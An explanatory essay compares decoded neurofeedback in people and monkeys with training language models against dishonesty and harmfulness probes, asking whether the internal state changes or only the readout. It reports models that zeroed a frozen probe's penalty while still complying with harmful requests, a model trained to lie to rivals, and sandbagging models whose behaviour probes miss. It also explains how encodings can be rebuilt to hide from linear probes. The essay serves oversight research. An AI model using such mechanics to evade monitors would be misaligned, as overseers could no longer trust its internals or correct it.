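# Does training toward a decoded safe state change the state or only the readout?

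## What is decoded, what is trained, and what would count as a change of state

Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers both use training toward a decoded state. They build a decoder, which estimates an internal condition of a brain or a neural network from its measured activity, and then use the decoder's score as the goal of training. Neuroscientists apply the method to people and animals to learn how brain activity produces behaviour and to treat disorders such as phobias. Machine-learning researchers apply it to language models, the systems behind chatbots, in the hope of making them more honest or less likely to help with harmful requests.

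The *state* is the internal condition that produces the behaviour or experience of interest, such as fear or an inclination to deceive. The *readout* is the decoder's numerical estimate of that condition. Training targets the readout, although the trainer wants to change the state. If the readout moves toward the safe value, the state may have changed, or it may persist in a form the decoder misses.

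Cushing, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias*, used the method on people who each feared at least two kinds of animal. While each participant lay in a scanner, a classifier used activity in a visual area to estimate how strongly the brain was representing one of those animals, such as a spider. Participants earned a reward for higher estimates, but nobody told them what the estimates measured. In this sample of 18 people, the amygdala, a brain structure involved in learning about threats, responded less to pictures of the targeted animal after training, but its response to pictures of the other animal did not decrease.

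The participants earned rewards for producing more of the spider pattern, in the hope of reducing their fear. Cushing and colleagues doubt that the visual pattern represents fear, since the same signals appear in people who report no fear of spiders. So the trained readout measures the representation of spiders, and fear must be measured separately. Other studies directly reward a lower reading. In *Amygdala electrical-finger-print (AmygEFP) NeuroFeedback guided by individually-tailored Trauma script*, a study of post-traumatic stress disorder, a recording of the patient's own trauma story grew quieter as estimated amygdala activity fell.

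The language-model case comes from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). A classifier scored the internal activity of Qwen3-14B for dishonesty, and training adjusted the model to lower the score. The classifier kept adapting as the model changed. On MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has stated, honesty rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of classifier. But when the same researchers trained models against a fixed classifier of harmful content, the penalty fell to zero while the models kept complying with harmful requests.

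Results of the second kind are why the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". A model trained this way may learn to evade the tools that auditors need. Nanda (2026) defends research on the method in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*, but leaves open whether using it in the most advanced models would do more good than harm.

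### How decoded neurofeedback works

In *neurofeedback* training, a person or animal sees a measure of its own brain activity or is rewarded according to it. In *decoded neurofeedback* (DecNef), a classifier computes that measure from a pattern recorded by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small volumes of tissue called voxels. *Conducting decoded neurofeedback studies* (Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues, 2021) sets out the procedure.

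The procedure begins with a session for building the decoder. The participant performs a task in the scanner with two kinds of trial, such as attending to a picture and not attending to it. A learning algorithm then finds a weight for each voxel so that the weighted sum of the signals separates the two kinds of trial. Researchers usually fit a separate decoder for each person because patterns differ between individuals. The comparison category matters as much as the target, because a decoder fitted to tell spiders from houses might respond to any animal.

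Training follows a baseline test of behaviour. In the phobia trial each round opened with six seconds of rest, and then the participant had six seconds to change their brain activity by whatever mental strategy they liked. A computer needed about four more seconds to produce the readout. If x is the list of voxel signals, w the weights and b a constant, a typical decoder computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

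a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely the current pattern is to belong to the target category. The participant sees p as the size of a disc, and a bigger disc usually means more money. Most protocols run 16 rounds at a stretch and roughly ten such runs in a session, over three to ten sessions.

Experimenters give no hint about what to think, because a suggested strategy could produce the effect without the feedback. Participants in the phobia trial reported thinking about family, doing mental arithmetic or picturing the disc growing. At the end, the experimenters repeat the test of behaviour. They may also ask participants to guess what the training was for, and guesses at chance level suggest that the participants did not know.

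How this training produces its effects is still uncertain. Reward may make the target pattern more frequent, as it would any rewarded action. Or the pattern may occur now and then anyway, and pairing it with money may weaken its link to threat. Which explanation is right affects how the results should be interpreted. Evidence that training moved the intended brain signal is called *target engagement*. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues note that the readout often takes at least four sessions to rise, although fear responses have fallen in shorter studies. A flat readout therefore does not prove that training did nothing.

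### Probes and steering vectors

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. The *activation* is the vector of numbers it computes at a given layer and token. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from activations. To fit a probe for dishonesty, a researcher collects honest and dishonest answers, runs the model over them and records the activation h at each token. The researcher then looks for weights w and a constant b that make the score z = w·h + b positive for dishonest answers and negative for honest ones. Apart from the final curve, the brain decoder performs the same calculation. Researchers grade a probe by its *AUROC*, which measures how well its scores separate two classes. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks the classes in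 reverse.

To train against a probe, researchers have the model write an answer and use the probe to score each token. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, the penalty for a token with score z is max(0, 1 + z), which is zero once z falls to −1, some way inside the honest region. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, then calculates how a small change in each trainable weight would alter the penalty and adjusts the weights to reduce it. A second loss term discourages changes to the model's answers on ordinary requests.

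The way a model encodes a property can change as its weights change, which researchers call *representation drift*. A *frozen probe*, fitted before training and left unchanged, may then decode the property less accurately. A *refitted probe* is fitted again on the changed model's activations, during or after training.

A *steering vector* is a direction in activation space that shifts the model's behaviour when added to its activations. A common way to compute one is to subtract the average activation over honest answers from the average over dishonest ones. Adding this vector pushes the model toward dishonesty, and subtracting it pushes the model toward honesty. Researchers can also remove a direction from the activations, which is called ablation.

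A probe's reading depends on its labels, and deception is hard to label precisely. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that deception probes may respond to things that accompany deception, such as role-play, villainous characters or high-stakes vocabulary. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) is more favourable to probes fitted on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. It found that the choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance and the choice of training data 2.5%, and infers that such probes detect the intent to deceive. That is possible, but the performance of a probe that only detected an instruction to lie would also depend on the instruction's wording.

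### Four outcomes

Training may have changed the state, changed only the readout, changed behaviour without changing the state, or taught the subject nothing. The table gives the results expected in each case, relative to a control condition.

| What happened | Trained readout | Behaviour in new situations | Independent measure of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state changed | Usually improves | Improves | Improves |
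| Only the readout changed | Improves | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Behaviour changed by another route | May or may not improve | May improve, often unevenly | Stays the same |
| The subject learned nothing | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Training can change behaviour without changing the underlying state, and this is easy to mistake for success. Cushing and colleagues had to exclude two participants who closed their eyes or turned away from the pictures during the fear test. A person who looks away may well show less amygdala activity and still be just as afraid of spiders. *Alignment via Training Against Probes* trained a model against a harmfulness probe and asked it how to make a bomb. The model interpreted "bomb" as a very good dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. This answer is harmless, but it doesn't show whether the model has become less inclined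 to help with harm or has learned to misread such requests.

The control condition matters because people improve for many reasons. *Amygdala downregulation training using fMRI neurofeedback in post-traumatic stress disorder* reports a trial with 25 patients. Thirty days later, those who received real feedback had gained more control over the amygdala than those who received sham feedback. Symptoms improved in both groups, but not significantly more with real feedback. This is roughly what we would expect if training changed only the readout, although a trial this small could easily miss a modest benefit.

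Mixtures are likely in practice. A state may change a little while the readout changes a lot.

### Tests that tell the outcomes apart

A *held-out measure* is a test of the state that was not used in training. The most useful one is behaviour in new situations, because it is evidence about the model's *disposition*, a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, including ones not used in training. Qwen3-14B was trained on prompts that instructed it to deceive and tested on a different kind, which pressed it to contradict itself, so its gain in honesty counts for more than a lower probe score would. Still, the same behaviour can have different causes. Gupta and colleagues point out that a deceptive-looking answer can come from confusion about the instructions, role-play, a learned habit of finishing the task, or a goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector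 for AIs* (2025) adds that when such answers are labelled by external criteria, the label may depend on what the labeller knows rather than on what the model intended.

Careful design can narrow the gap. In one test from *Telling FIBS* (2026), the researchers asked the model each multiple-choice question ten times and kept only questions it answered the same way every time. They then added a hint favoring a different answer and discarded responses that mentioned the hint's source. The remaining statements are false according to the model's own earlier answers, but the transcript does not show this.

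A second, independent measure guards against flaws particular to the first. Fear can be measured by amygdala activity, skin conductance (a measure of sweating) and people's own ratings, which may not agree. Cushing and colleagues predicted before their trial that the bodily measures would fall and the ratings would not change, so whether such training reduces "fear" depends partly on how one defines fear. With models, a second probe offers less protection than it seems to if its training examples have the same flaws as the first probe's.

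Researchers often refit a probe after training. If the refitted probe still separates honest from dishonest text, the model still represents the difference, but this does not show whether the model is disposed to deceive. An honest model also needs to represent the difference, if only to recognise false statements when it reads them. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used rewards to train a model to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The model lied to the rival every time, yet a probe fitted on labelled examples of both situations recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000. (The prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have read a retained copy of it.) Refitted probes also scored highly on Qwen3-14B after it became more honest under training (0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before).

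Refitting a probe can also create differences that aren't in the model. Jayabahu gave one model 14 versions of its standing instructions without changing its weights. Probes refitted for each version had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on the rival trials, whereas one frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Frozen and refitted probes are therefore worth reporting side by side.

The case for a causal role is stronger if researchers intervene on the state directly, which in brains means stimulation. When a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex makes a finger move, the pulse clearly came first. Kvamme, Ros and Overgaard (2022), in *Can neurofeedback provide evidence of direct brain-behavior causality?*, argue that neurofeedback lacks this advantage, because the person generates the trained activity and an upstream process may drive both the activity and the behaviour. In their example, people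 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder who learn to relax their muscles improve about as much as those who receive brain-wave feedback, yet it would be odd to conclude that muscles cause the disorder. They regard DecNef without instructed strategies as the strongest case for causality that neurofeedback currently offers, though not a conclusive one.

Researchers can add or delete a direction in a model's activations and observe the effect. Ablating the directions that carry refusal raised an ordinary Llama 3 model's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of models trained against continuously updated harmfulness probes by at most 0.07. Those models' harmless answers evidently do not depend on the ablated directions, but the experiment does not establish what produces them. Steering has a similar limit, since a vector that can make a model lie may not be what causes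 it to lie unprompted.

Persistence shows that a change is a lasting disposition rather than a passing effect of the session, but not whether the change is in the state or only in the readout. In the post-traumatic stress trial, for example, the effect that outlasted training was control of the brain signal. A model's weights do not change on their own over time, so the nearest equivalent test is whether the change survives further training or deliberate attack.

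Side effects bear on *specificity*, the degree to which training changes the intended state and nothing else. In the trial by Cushing and colleagues, the second phobia tested specificity. *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance* gives its specificity check in its title. For models, researchers test general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. They also read the output, because a low harmfulness score can come with disrupted text. This was the case for a large share of the low scores in *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, although the honesty-trained model stayed coherent. The absence of side effects does not show that the intended state changed, because a model that has only learned to evade a probe may keep all its other abilities.

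### Where brains and models differ

A person in a scanner learns by reward. Each round yields one number, several seconds late, and the person, who can't rewire their brain at will, has to find by trial and error what raises it. Gradient descent uses far more information, because it computes which way to move every trainable weight. In principle it can alter every weight in the model, though in practice researchers often train a small set of added weights. Gradient descent is therefore much better able to find a change that satisfies the probe without changing the behaviour, if one exists. The difference is smaller when a model also receives the probe's score only as a reward. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difference in another way, by showing models example sentences labelled by the models' own activations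 and asking them to produce more of one kind, without changing any weights.

Measurement also differs. fMRI records blood flow, which tracks the activity of many neurons slowly and indirectly, so the decoder may miss some changes in the brain. With a model, a researcher can read every activation exactly, run the same prompt before and after training, and refit the probe after each step. DecNef keeps its decoder fixed during training, and Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues mention an adaptive decoder only as a future possibility.

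The essay *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* argues that the human brain already trains on its own internal activations, since people find it rewarding just to believe that a distant friend is happy. But it agrees with critics of straightforward uses of this idea in language models.

Brain studies of fear have a clear advantage over studies of deceptive intent in language models. A frightened person can say so, and may also sweat, flinch or refuse to enter a room, and centuries of ordinary experience connect these signs to fear. No comparable experience connects a model's outputs to a state of deceptive intent, so researchers have to define that state before they can check whether training changed it.

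## Theory: how a decoded score can improve while the state stays the same

Suppose researchers agree on what the state is and have labelled every example correctly. Training toward a better score can still miss the state, because very different patterns of activity can produce the same number. Take the linear readout z = w·h + b and add some vector d to the activation h. The score becomes

w·(h + d) + b = z + w·d,

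so it stays the same whenever w·d = 0, that is, whenever d lies at right angles to w. An activation made of 4,000 numbers has 3,999 independent directions of this kind. Brain decoders have the same blind spot. The curve that turns their weighted sum into a probability doesn't help, since equal sums give equal probabilities.

Whether training leaves the state behind depends partly on the direction in which it moves the activation.

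### A worked example

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, h1 and h2. Benign requests produce (0, 0) and harmful requests produce (2, 2). The model behaves harmfully whenever 0.6·h1 + 0.8·h2 exceeds 1. A researcher fits the probe z = h1 − 1, which scores benign requests at −1 and harmful ones at +1, giving an AUROC of 1. The researcher then freezes the probe.

Training now lowers z with the penalty max(0, 1 + z). Since z depends only on h1, gradient descent reduces h1 and leaves h2 unchanged. It stops at (0, 2), where z is −1 and the penalty is zero. The behaviour score there is 1.6, so the harmful behaviour persists. Harmful and benign requests now differ only in h2, so if the researcher refits the probe, the new probe is z = h2 − 1. Training against this probe moves the activation to (0, 0), and the behaviour stops.

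| Stage | Activation | Frozen probe, h1 − 1 | Refitted probe, h2 − 1 | 0.6·h1 + 0.8·h2 | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (2, 2) | 1 | 1 | 2.8 | Yes |
| After training against the frozen probe | (0, 2) | −1 | 1 | 1.6 | Yes |
| After training against the refitted probe | (0, 0) | −1 | −1 | 0 | No |

The choice of probe matters as much as the refitting. The probe z = (h1 + h2)/2 − 1 gives the same two scores before training, but its direction runs straight from the benign activation to the harmful one. Training against it would take (2, 2) directly to (0, 0), even if the researcher never refitted it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of direction, the difference between the two groups' average activations, worked better than probes fitted for accurate detection when training image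 classifiers not to rely on a picture's background. This probe can also mislead, because the activation (−6, 6) scores −1, the same as (0, 0), but has a behaviour score of 1.2. Gradient descent on this penalty alone would not go there from (2, 2).

The example also leaves out the rest of the network. The rule 0.6·h1 + 0.8·h2 stands for the later layers, which in a real model may be learning too. If training against the refitted probe stops slightly short of (0, 0), at (0, 0.3), the behaviour score under the original rule is 0.24, which is harmless. But if the later layers then raise their weight on h2 from 0.8 to 4, the score becomes 1.2 and the behaviour returns, even though the activation is still close to the benign one. At exactly (0, 0), these two numbers no longer distinguish harmful requests from benign ones, but a real network could still encode the difference elsewhere in the activation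 or at another token.

### When the task still rewards the state

In the worked example nothing works to restore the harmful state, which survives only because the frozen probe never touched h2. Fel and colleagues analyse a harder case, in which the model's main task rewards the very information that researchers want it to ignore. Their simplest model has an encoder that turns inputs into activations, a filter that deletes the direction carrying an unwanted feature, and a linear output. The filter plays the part of an extremely strong penalty on a frozen probe. Just after the deletion, a new encoding of the feature begins to grow at a rate of about

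‖Pw‖ · β,

where Pw is the part of the output's weights that the filter leaves intact, and β measures how much the feature helps to predict the right answer. The deleted direction receives no gradient, so the new encoding grows at right angles to it, along the direction from which the output already reads the useful features. In a simulation, the correlation between the unwanted feature and what the output read rose from 0.02 to 0.61.

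If the unwanted information is useless for the task, the factor β is zero and this mechanism does not rebuild that information. But if a model earns reward by cheating, β is large, and training against a frozen probe competes with the reward for cheating.

Fel and colleagues tested refitting the filter as a remedy in a small simulated network with a nonlinear layer on each side of the filter. The best possible accuracy on the task was 0.806 with the unwanted feature and 0.652 without it. When they refitted every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt a linear encoding between refits, and a linear probe explained at least 90% of the feature's variation. When they refitted every 10 steps or more often, a linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the variation, but a nonlinear probe explained 99%. Accuracy stayed at 0.80, so the network was still using the feature.

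The network had come to store the unwanted feature, u, roughly as its product with a useful feature, c. Here u is +1 or −1, and c is positive as often as negative. The product u·c averages zero for either value of u, so linear probing finds no difference between the two values. A later layer that also has access to c can recover u, because (u·c)·c = u·c², which has the same sign as u. The later layers have to learn to do this. When the researchers removed the layer above the filter, the product was still present, but accuracy fell to 0.50.

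This result comes from one run of a toy network, and the filter deletes a direction, whereas real training only penalises it. But it shows that frequent refitting can hide a feature from every linear probe at that layer while the network still uses it. Researchers who refit a linear probe during training have reason to check the result with a nonlinear probe, and above all by testing the model's behaviour.

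### The score as a loss and the score as a reward

A trainer can either backpropagate through a probe's score or use the score as a reward. The difference follows from the product rule. Let π(y) be the probability that the model answers a prompt with the text y, let z(y) be the probe's score for the activations behind that text, and let c(z) be the cost that the trainer attaches to the score. The expected cost is

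J = Σ π(y) · c(z(y)),

summed over all possible texts. Both π and z depend on the model's weights, so the gradient with respect to the weights has two parts:

∇J = Σ ∇π(y) · c(z(y)) + Σ π(y) · c′(z(y)) · ∇z(y).

Since ∇π = π · ∇log π, each part is an average over text that the model samples:

∇J = E[c(z) · ∇log π(y)] + E[c′(z) · ∇z(y)].

The text term is the average containing ∇log π, and the activation term is the average containing ∇z. Fel and colleagues derive the same split for costs that build up token by token. The text term is the policy gradient from reinforcement learning. It weights the log-probability of each sampled text by that text's cost, without differentiating the cost. Reward training uses only the text term, whereas backpropagation through the probe adds the activation term.

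Suppose a model refuses a harmful request half the time, with a penalty of 0, and gives instructions the other half, with a penalty of 2. The average penalty is 1. It falls to 0 if the model always refuses, or if it gives instructions as often as before but with activations that the probe scores as safe. If a small change to the weights alters the activations in this second way and leaves the probability of every text the same, log π is constant along that change. The text term is therefore zero, and reward training has no tendency to make the change. The activation term is not zero, and it pushes the weights toward the change. Nanda, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, says that differentiating through a probe gives "strong gradient signals on how to break it".

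Reward training still puts some pressure on the activations, though indirectly. The same weights produce the text and the activations, so an update that makes refusals more likely also shifts the activations somewhat, and the next round of scoring uses the shifted ones. (Computing the reward on a frozen copy of the model avoids this.)

A more serious weakness is that the model can learn to produce harmful text that the probe scores as safe. Suppose the model occasionally presents its instructions as fiction, and the probe gives this version a cost of 0. The text term favours the fictional version over plain instructions, just as it favours a refusal. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* concedes that reward would not create a deceptive plan that escapes the probe, but that if one occurred by chance, the system would learn to repeat it. How often this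 happens depends on how common such text is at the start, since policy gradient updates use only what the model samples.

Researchers who train image generators face a similar choice between backpropagation and policy optimisation. *ReDiF* (2025) notes that backpropagation follows the scoring network's gradient exactly, including in directions that raise the score without improving the picture. Policy optimisation follows that gradient only on average, with noise from random sampling, and is "not immune" to the same exploitation. It can also use scores that have no useful gradient, such as the compressed image's file size.

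### Reward learning in a brain

The protection that reward offers a language model depends on where the randomness is. A language model varies its text at random, and the probe reads the activations behind the text. In neurofeedback, the activity that earns the reward itself fluctuates from trial to trial. Write it as a + ξ, where a is the person's typical activity and ξ a random fluctuation. Suppose the brain shifts a toward fluctuations that earned more than usual. With a linear decoder the extra reward is w·ξ, so the average shift is proportional to

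E[(w·ξ) ξ] = Cw,

where C is the covariance matrix of the fluctuations, which records how strongly they vary and which of them vary together. If the fluctuations are equally large and independent in every direction, Cw points along w. Trial and error then moves activity in the decoder's own direction, as backpropagation would, only more slowly.

Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022), in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, studied this kind of learning in simulated networks that move a cursor through a decoder. Their reward learner follows the true gradient on average without access to the decoder's weights. A learner that works from the cursor's errors has to estimate how each neuron affects the cursor, and mistakes in that estimate bias what it learns. They propose telling the two apart by comparing observed changes in neural activity with those each rule predicts,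 but they tested this only on simulated data.

Natural fluctuations are not independent, and this can change the outcome. In the worked example, suppose that h1 and h2 vary equally, with a correlation of 0.9. The frozen probe still reads only h1, so w = (1, 0), but the average shift now lies along (1, 0.9). Lowering the score by trial and error takes the activation from (2, 2) to (0, 0.2), where the behaviour score is 0.16 and the harmful behaviour has stopped. The same probe that failed before succeeds here because the natural correlation makes h2 fall along with h1.

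A dispute over an early DecNef experiment bears on how strong such coupling is in people. Participants learned to produce the visual-cortex pattern that belongs to stripes at a particular angle, and afterwards they were better at detecting stripes at that angle. Huang (2016), in *Hebbian Plasticity for Improving Perceptual Decisions*, objected that different mental strategies, and different neurons within a voxel, could produce the same voxel pattern. Huang also doubted that trial and error could search so many possible patterns in about 100 trials. Shibata, Sasaki and colleagues (2016), in *Response to Comment on "Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback"*, replied that the search is much smaller. Their decoders used 239 voxels on average, but ten patterns of joint variation accounted for 60% of the variance during training, compared with about 4% if the voxels had varied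 independently. In one representative participant, activity on the fifth day of training also resembled the activity evoked by real stripes.

This partly answers Huang. If activity can vary in only a few ways, there are fewer ways for reward to raise the score without producing the intended pattern. But even with ten shared patterns, activity can change in nine directions without affecting a linear decoder's output, and 40% of the variance lies outside those patterns. An analysis of voxels also cannot show which neurons were active inside each voxel. For evidence about the neurons, Shibata and colleagues rely mainly on the improvement in perception, which is a held-out measure.

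There is some evidence that people learn DecNef tasks by reward. Azimi Asrari and Peters (2025), in *Characterizing higher-order representations through generative diffusion models explains human decoded neurofeedback performance*, fitted computer models to each of 45 participants in three earlier experiments. One kind of model learned from the decoder's output as a reward, and the other backpropagated through the same decoder. Both matched the participants' voxel patterns equally well, but the reward learners explained 73–78% of the differences in how much reward people earned, compared with 8–32% for backpropagation. The reward learners also had an extra training objective, predicting noise in the brain data, so the result doesn't show that reward alone made the difference.

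### Decodable does not mean causal

Many studies rely on the *decoder's dictum*, the inference that if a classifier can read a variable from brain activity, the brain represents and uses that variable. *DecNefLab* (Olza, Santana and Soto, 2025) explains that successful decoding shows only that the information is available to the experimenter. A pattern might reliably accompany fear without affecting anything the person does. Training could then remove the pattern completely and leave the fear unchanged.

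For example, Jayabahu's probe read a language model's secret bit perfectly even while the model lied about it to its rival. Yet adding the probe's direction to the activations, at up to 1.35 times their typical size, made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a different model, adding the direction at 2.18 times the typical size produced truthful answers on 57% of the rival trials where the bit was 1. This doesn't show that the model was using the bit, because adding the same direction on every trial may simply bias the model toward answering 1.

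The problem is harder in neurofeedback. Kvamme and colleagues base their worry about upstream causes on a standard account of causation from the philosopher James Woodward. To show that brain activity X causes behaviour Y, an experimenter must change X without also changing another cause, Z, that affects Y without going through X. Neurofeedback cannot guarantee this, because if activity in a controlling region Z drives X within the rewarded time window, the reward strengthens Z as well. Z, rather than X, may then change the behaviour.

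In one study, participants learned to reduce activity in the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in pain. Those who reduced it more also felt less pain. The researchers cautioned that signals from an upstream region might have driven the change in the cingulate. If those signals also reduced pain by another path, the improved readout would have accompanied the pain relief without causing it.

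If X affects Y through activity that lies between them, X still causes Y, just as a painkiller causes relief from a headache even though it works through a chain of biochemical steps. Kvamme and colleagues also point out that a patient need not care which brain process was responsible, as long as the benefit is reliable. The process matters more to someone who wants to use the readout afterwards as evidence. If Z caused the benefit, X could later return to its old level while the benefit remained, or the benefit could disappear while X stayed at its new level.

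### High reward without the target state

Olza and colleagues built DecNefLab, a simulation in which researchers can check whether a high score came with the right mental state. They can't check this directly in a human participant. The simulated participant is a neural network trained on small pictures of ten kinds of clothing. A point on a two-dimensional map represents the participant's mental state, and the picture the network generates from that point represents the brain scan. A classifier takes the picture and returns the probability that it shows a T-shirt, the target. The participant receives only this probability as its reward. It moves around the map at random, explores less when the reward rises, and goes back a step when the reward falls sharply.

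The classifier was trained only on pictures of T-shirts and one alternative. When the alternative was trousers, it gave bags and shoes a high probability of being T-shirts, presumably because they look even less like trousers. Reward was therefore high across most of the map. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of 500 steps each, from 100 starting points. Reward rose in most of them, but simulated participants that started in low-reward areas ended up in different places and showed no preference for the T-shirt region. Those that started where reward was already high barely explored. Many of these simulations would have counted as successes by the usual standard of rising feedback.

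When the alternative was dresses, only a small part of the map earned a high reward. High scores were harder to get by accident, but the participants mostly failed to learn, because nearly everything they tried earned little. They had the same starting points and random numbers as before, so the classifier alone accounts for the difference. An experimenter might easily have labelled these participants "non-responders". Choosing a comparison category therefore involves a trade-off between rewarding the wrong states and giving people too little reward to learn from.

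The blind spot here does not come from the linear geometry described earlier, since this classifier is a nonlinear network. It comes from asking the classifier about pictures unlike any in its training data. The simulation can't show how often this happens in people. A real brain is less free to wander than a point on a map, and the artificial participant has no lasting plasticity. It does show that rising reward, even when it depends on genuine feedback, is weak evidence that the participant reached the target state. (With random feedback, the scores drifted toward chance.)

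### Probes that read something other than their label

A probe can also be accurate on all its training examples and still measure the wrong thing. In Jayabahu's game, the true bit is always the same as the answer the task prescribes when the model speaks to an ally. A researcher who fits a "truth probe" on ally trials therefore gives it exactly the labels that a "prescribed-answer probe" would get, and the two are one and the same probe. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so for that probe

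AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

Jayabahu calls this overlap perfect aliasing. On the model that always lied to rivals, a probe fitted on ally trials scored 0.006 for truth at the final layer, averaged over three training runs. It would be easy to read this as proof that the model had hidden or discarded the truth. In fact the probe ranked the rival trials almost perfectly in reverse, as a probe for the prescribed answer would, and the probe fitted on both kinds of trial still recovered the bit. (That probe had about twice as many training examples, so the separation of the labels may not explain the whole difference between the two.)

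When two variables are perfectly aliased in the training data, a probe fitted to that data could decode either one. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and on those trials the probes fitted to ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Testing on more ally trials does not resolve the ambiguity. Jayabahu's frozen and refitted probes both classified new ally trials perfectly, even in the case where they disagreed most about rival trials.

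This matters for training as well as monitoring. Suppose a trainer penalises the model whenever its answer differs from the bit that the probe decodes. If the probe follows the prescribed answer, a lie to a rival matches the decoded bit and incurs no penalty, so the total penalty could reach zero while the model still tells every lie. However, the probe that reads the truth more accurately is not necessarily better for changing behaviour. In a model instructed to lie to rivals, Jayabahu steered one layer with each probe's direction and counted truthful answers on rival trials where the bit was 1. The ally-fitted direction moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93%, while the direction that read the truth better moved it only between 37% and 52%.

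Probes may also depend on what the model writes about its behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tested probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Removing text that gave the behaviour away, such as revealing instructions or the model's own written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38 depending on the setting, where 1 is perfect. The paper also tested models trained to show the behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the bias probe scored 0.58, compared with 0.74 when the revealing text was present, and the sandbagging probe fell from 0.89 to 0.51, which is close to guessing. A model trained against such a probe might lower the probe's score just by no longer writing about what it is doing.

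## Recordings from animals rewarded for moving a decoder

In theory, reward can change a whole pattern of brain activity even if the decoder reads only part of it, as long as the parts naturally vary together. fMRI cannot easily measure how closely the parts vary together, because each voxel pools a very large number of neurons. Researchers who implant electrodes in animals can record dozens of neurons at once while rewarding the animal for the output of a decoder they designed.

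In most of these experiments, a monkey moves a cursor on a screen. The cursor's motion is the decoder's output by definition, so there is no separate state for the decoder to misread. But the recordings show how the rest of the neural activity changes as the score improves.

### Single neurons and their muscles

The neuroscientist Eberhard Fetz began this line of work with *Operant conditioning of cortical unit activity* (1969). Fetz gave monkeys a food pellet when a single neuron in the precentral cortex, a region that helps control movement, fired at a high rate. The monkeys usually also heard or saw a signal that tracked the firing rate. After several training sessions, they could raise the activity of a newly found neuron by 50 to 500 percent.

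Fetz and Finocchio (1971), in *Operant Conditioning of Specific Patterns of Neural and Muscular Activity*, tested whether reward could separate a neuron's activity from that of the muscles that normally contract when it fires. They held a monkey's arm still in a cast and recorded one neuron and four arm muscles. An electronic device, in effect a linear readout, added up the five signals with weights the experimenters set by hand and released fruit juice when the sum passed a threshold.

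The neuron described in most detail fired most strongly when the biceps contracted. When the reward depended only on the neuron's firing, every burst came with some muscle contraction. The experimenters then gave the muscles negative weights, so that contracting them counted against the reward. After about 15 minutes and 100 rewarded responses, the monkey was repeatedly producing bursts with no measurable muscle activity. With five other neurons, the same procedure cut muscle activity by 80 to 100 percent and barely weakened the bursts.

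If we treat the neuron as the readout and the contraction as the state, rewarding the readout alone changed the state too. The two separated only when the reward favoured separating them, and then they did so quickly. A natural correlation may therefore be poor protection when something else in the training rewards breaking it. Separating them in the other direction was less successful. When the monkey had to contract the biceps while keeping the neuron quiet, biceps activity rose by 300 percent but the neuron's activity fell by only 10 percent. By then the monkey had been working for seven hours and may have been tired or no longer thirsty.

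Fetz and Finocchio concluded that even a very consistent correlation between a neuron and a muscle is not enough to show that one drives the other. They also warned that separating their activity doesn't prove the two are unrelated, only that their relation is flexible.

Later experiments tested how specific such learning is. In *Operant control of precentral neurons* (1980), researchers rewarded two monkeys for controlling one neuron while recording another on the opposite side of the brain. Both neurons changed their firing when the task began, but as the monkeys gained control of the rewarded neuron, the other showed no further significant change. Comparing only the resting brain with the trained brain would have mixed up the effect of starting the task with the effect of learning it.

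This kind of learning can be very fast. In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, a single neuron in a mouse's motor cortex controlled the speed of a movable reward port. Across 78 sessions with ten mice, performance improved markedly within the first 40 trials, which took about seven minutes.

### Maps inside and outside the natural patterns

A decoder that reads one neuron can't show whether some combinations of activity are harder to produce than others. In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) tested whether some are, using a brain-computer interface that turned recorded brain activity directly into cursor movement. They recorded 85 to 91 units in the primary motor cortex of two monkeys, counting the spikes picked up by one electrode as a unit. The monkeys had to move the cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight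 targets around it.

Each day began with a short calibration, in which the researchers looked for groups of units that rose and fell together. They summarised the activity at each moment t by the strengths of ten such patterns, a list of ten numbers z_t. The velocity of the cursor, v_t, was

v_t = A·v_(t−1) + B·z_t + c,

where A smooths the motion, c is a constant, and B contains the weights that turn the ten strengths into horizontal and vertical speed. The *intrinsic manifold* is the ten-dimensional space that these patterns span, inside a space with one dimension for each unit.

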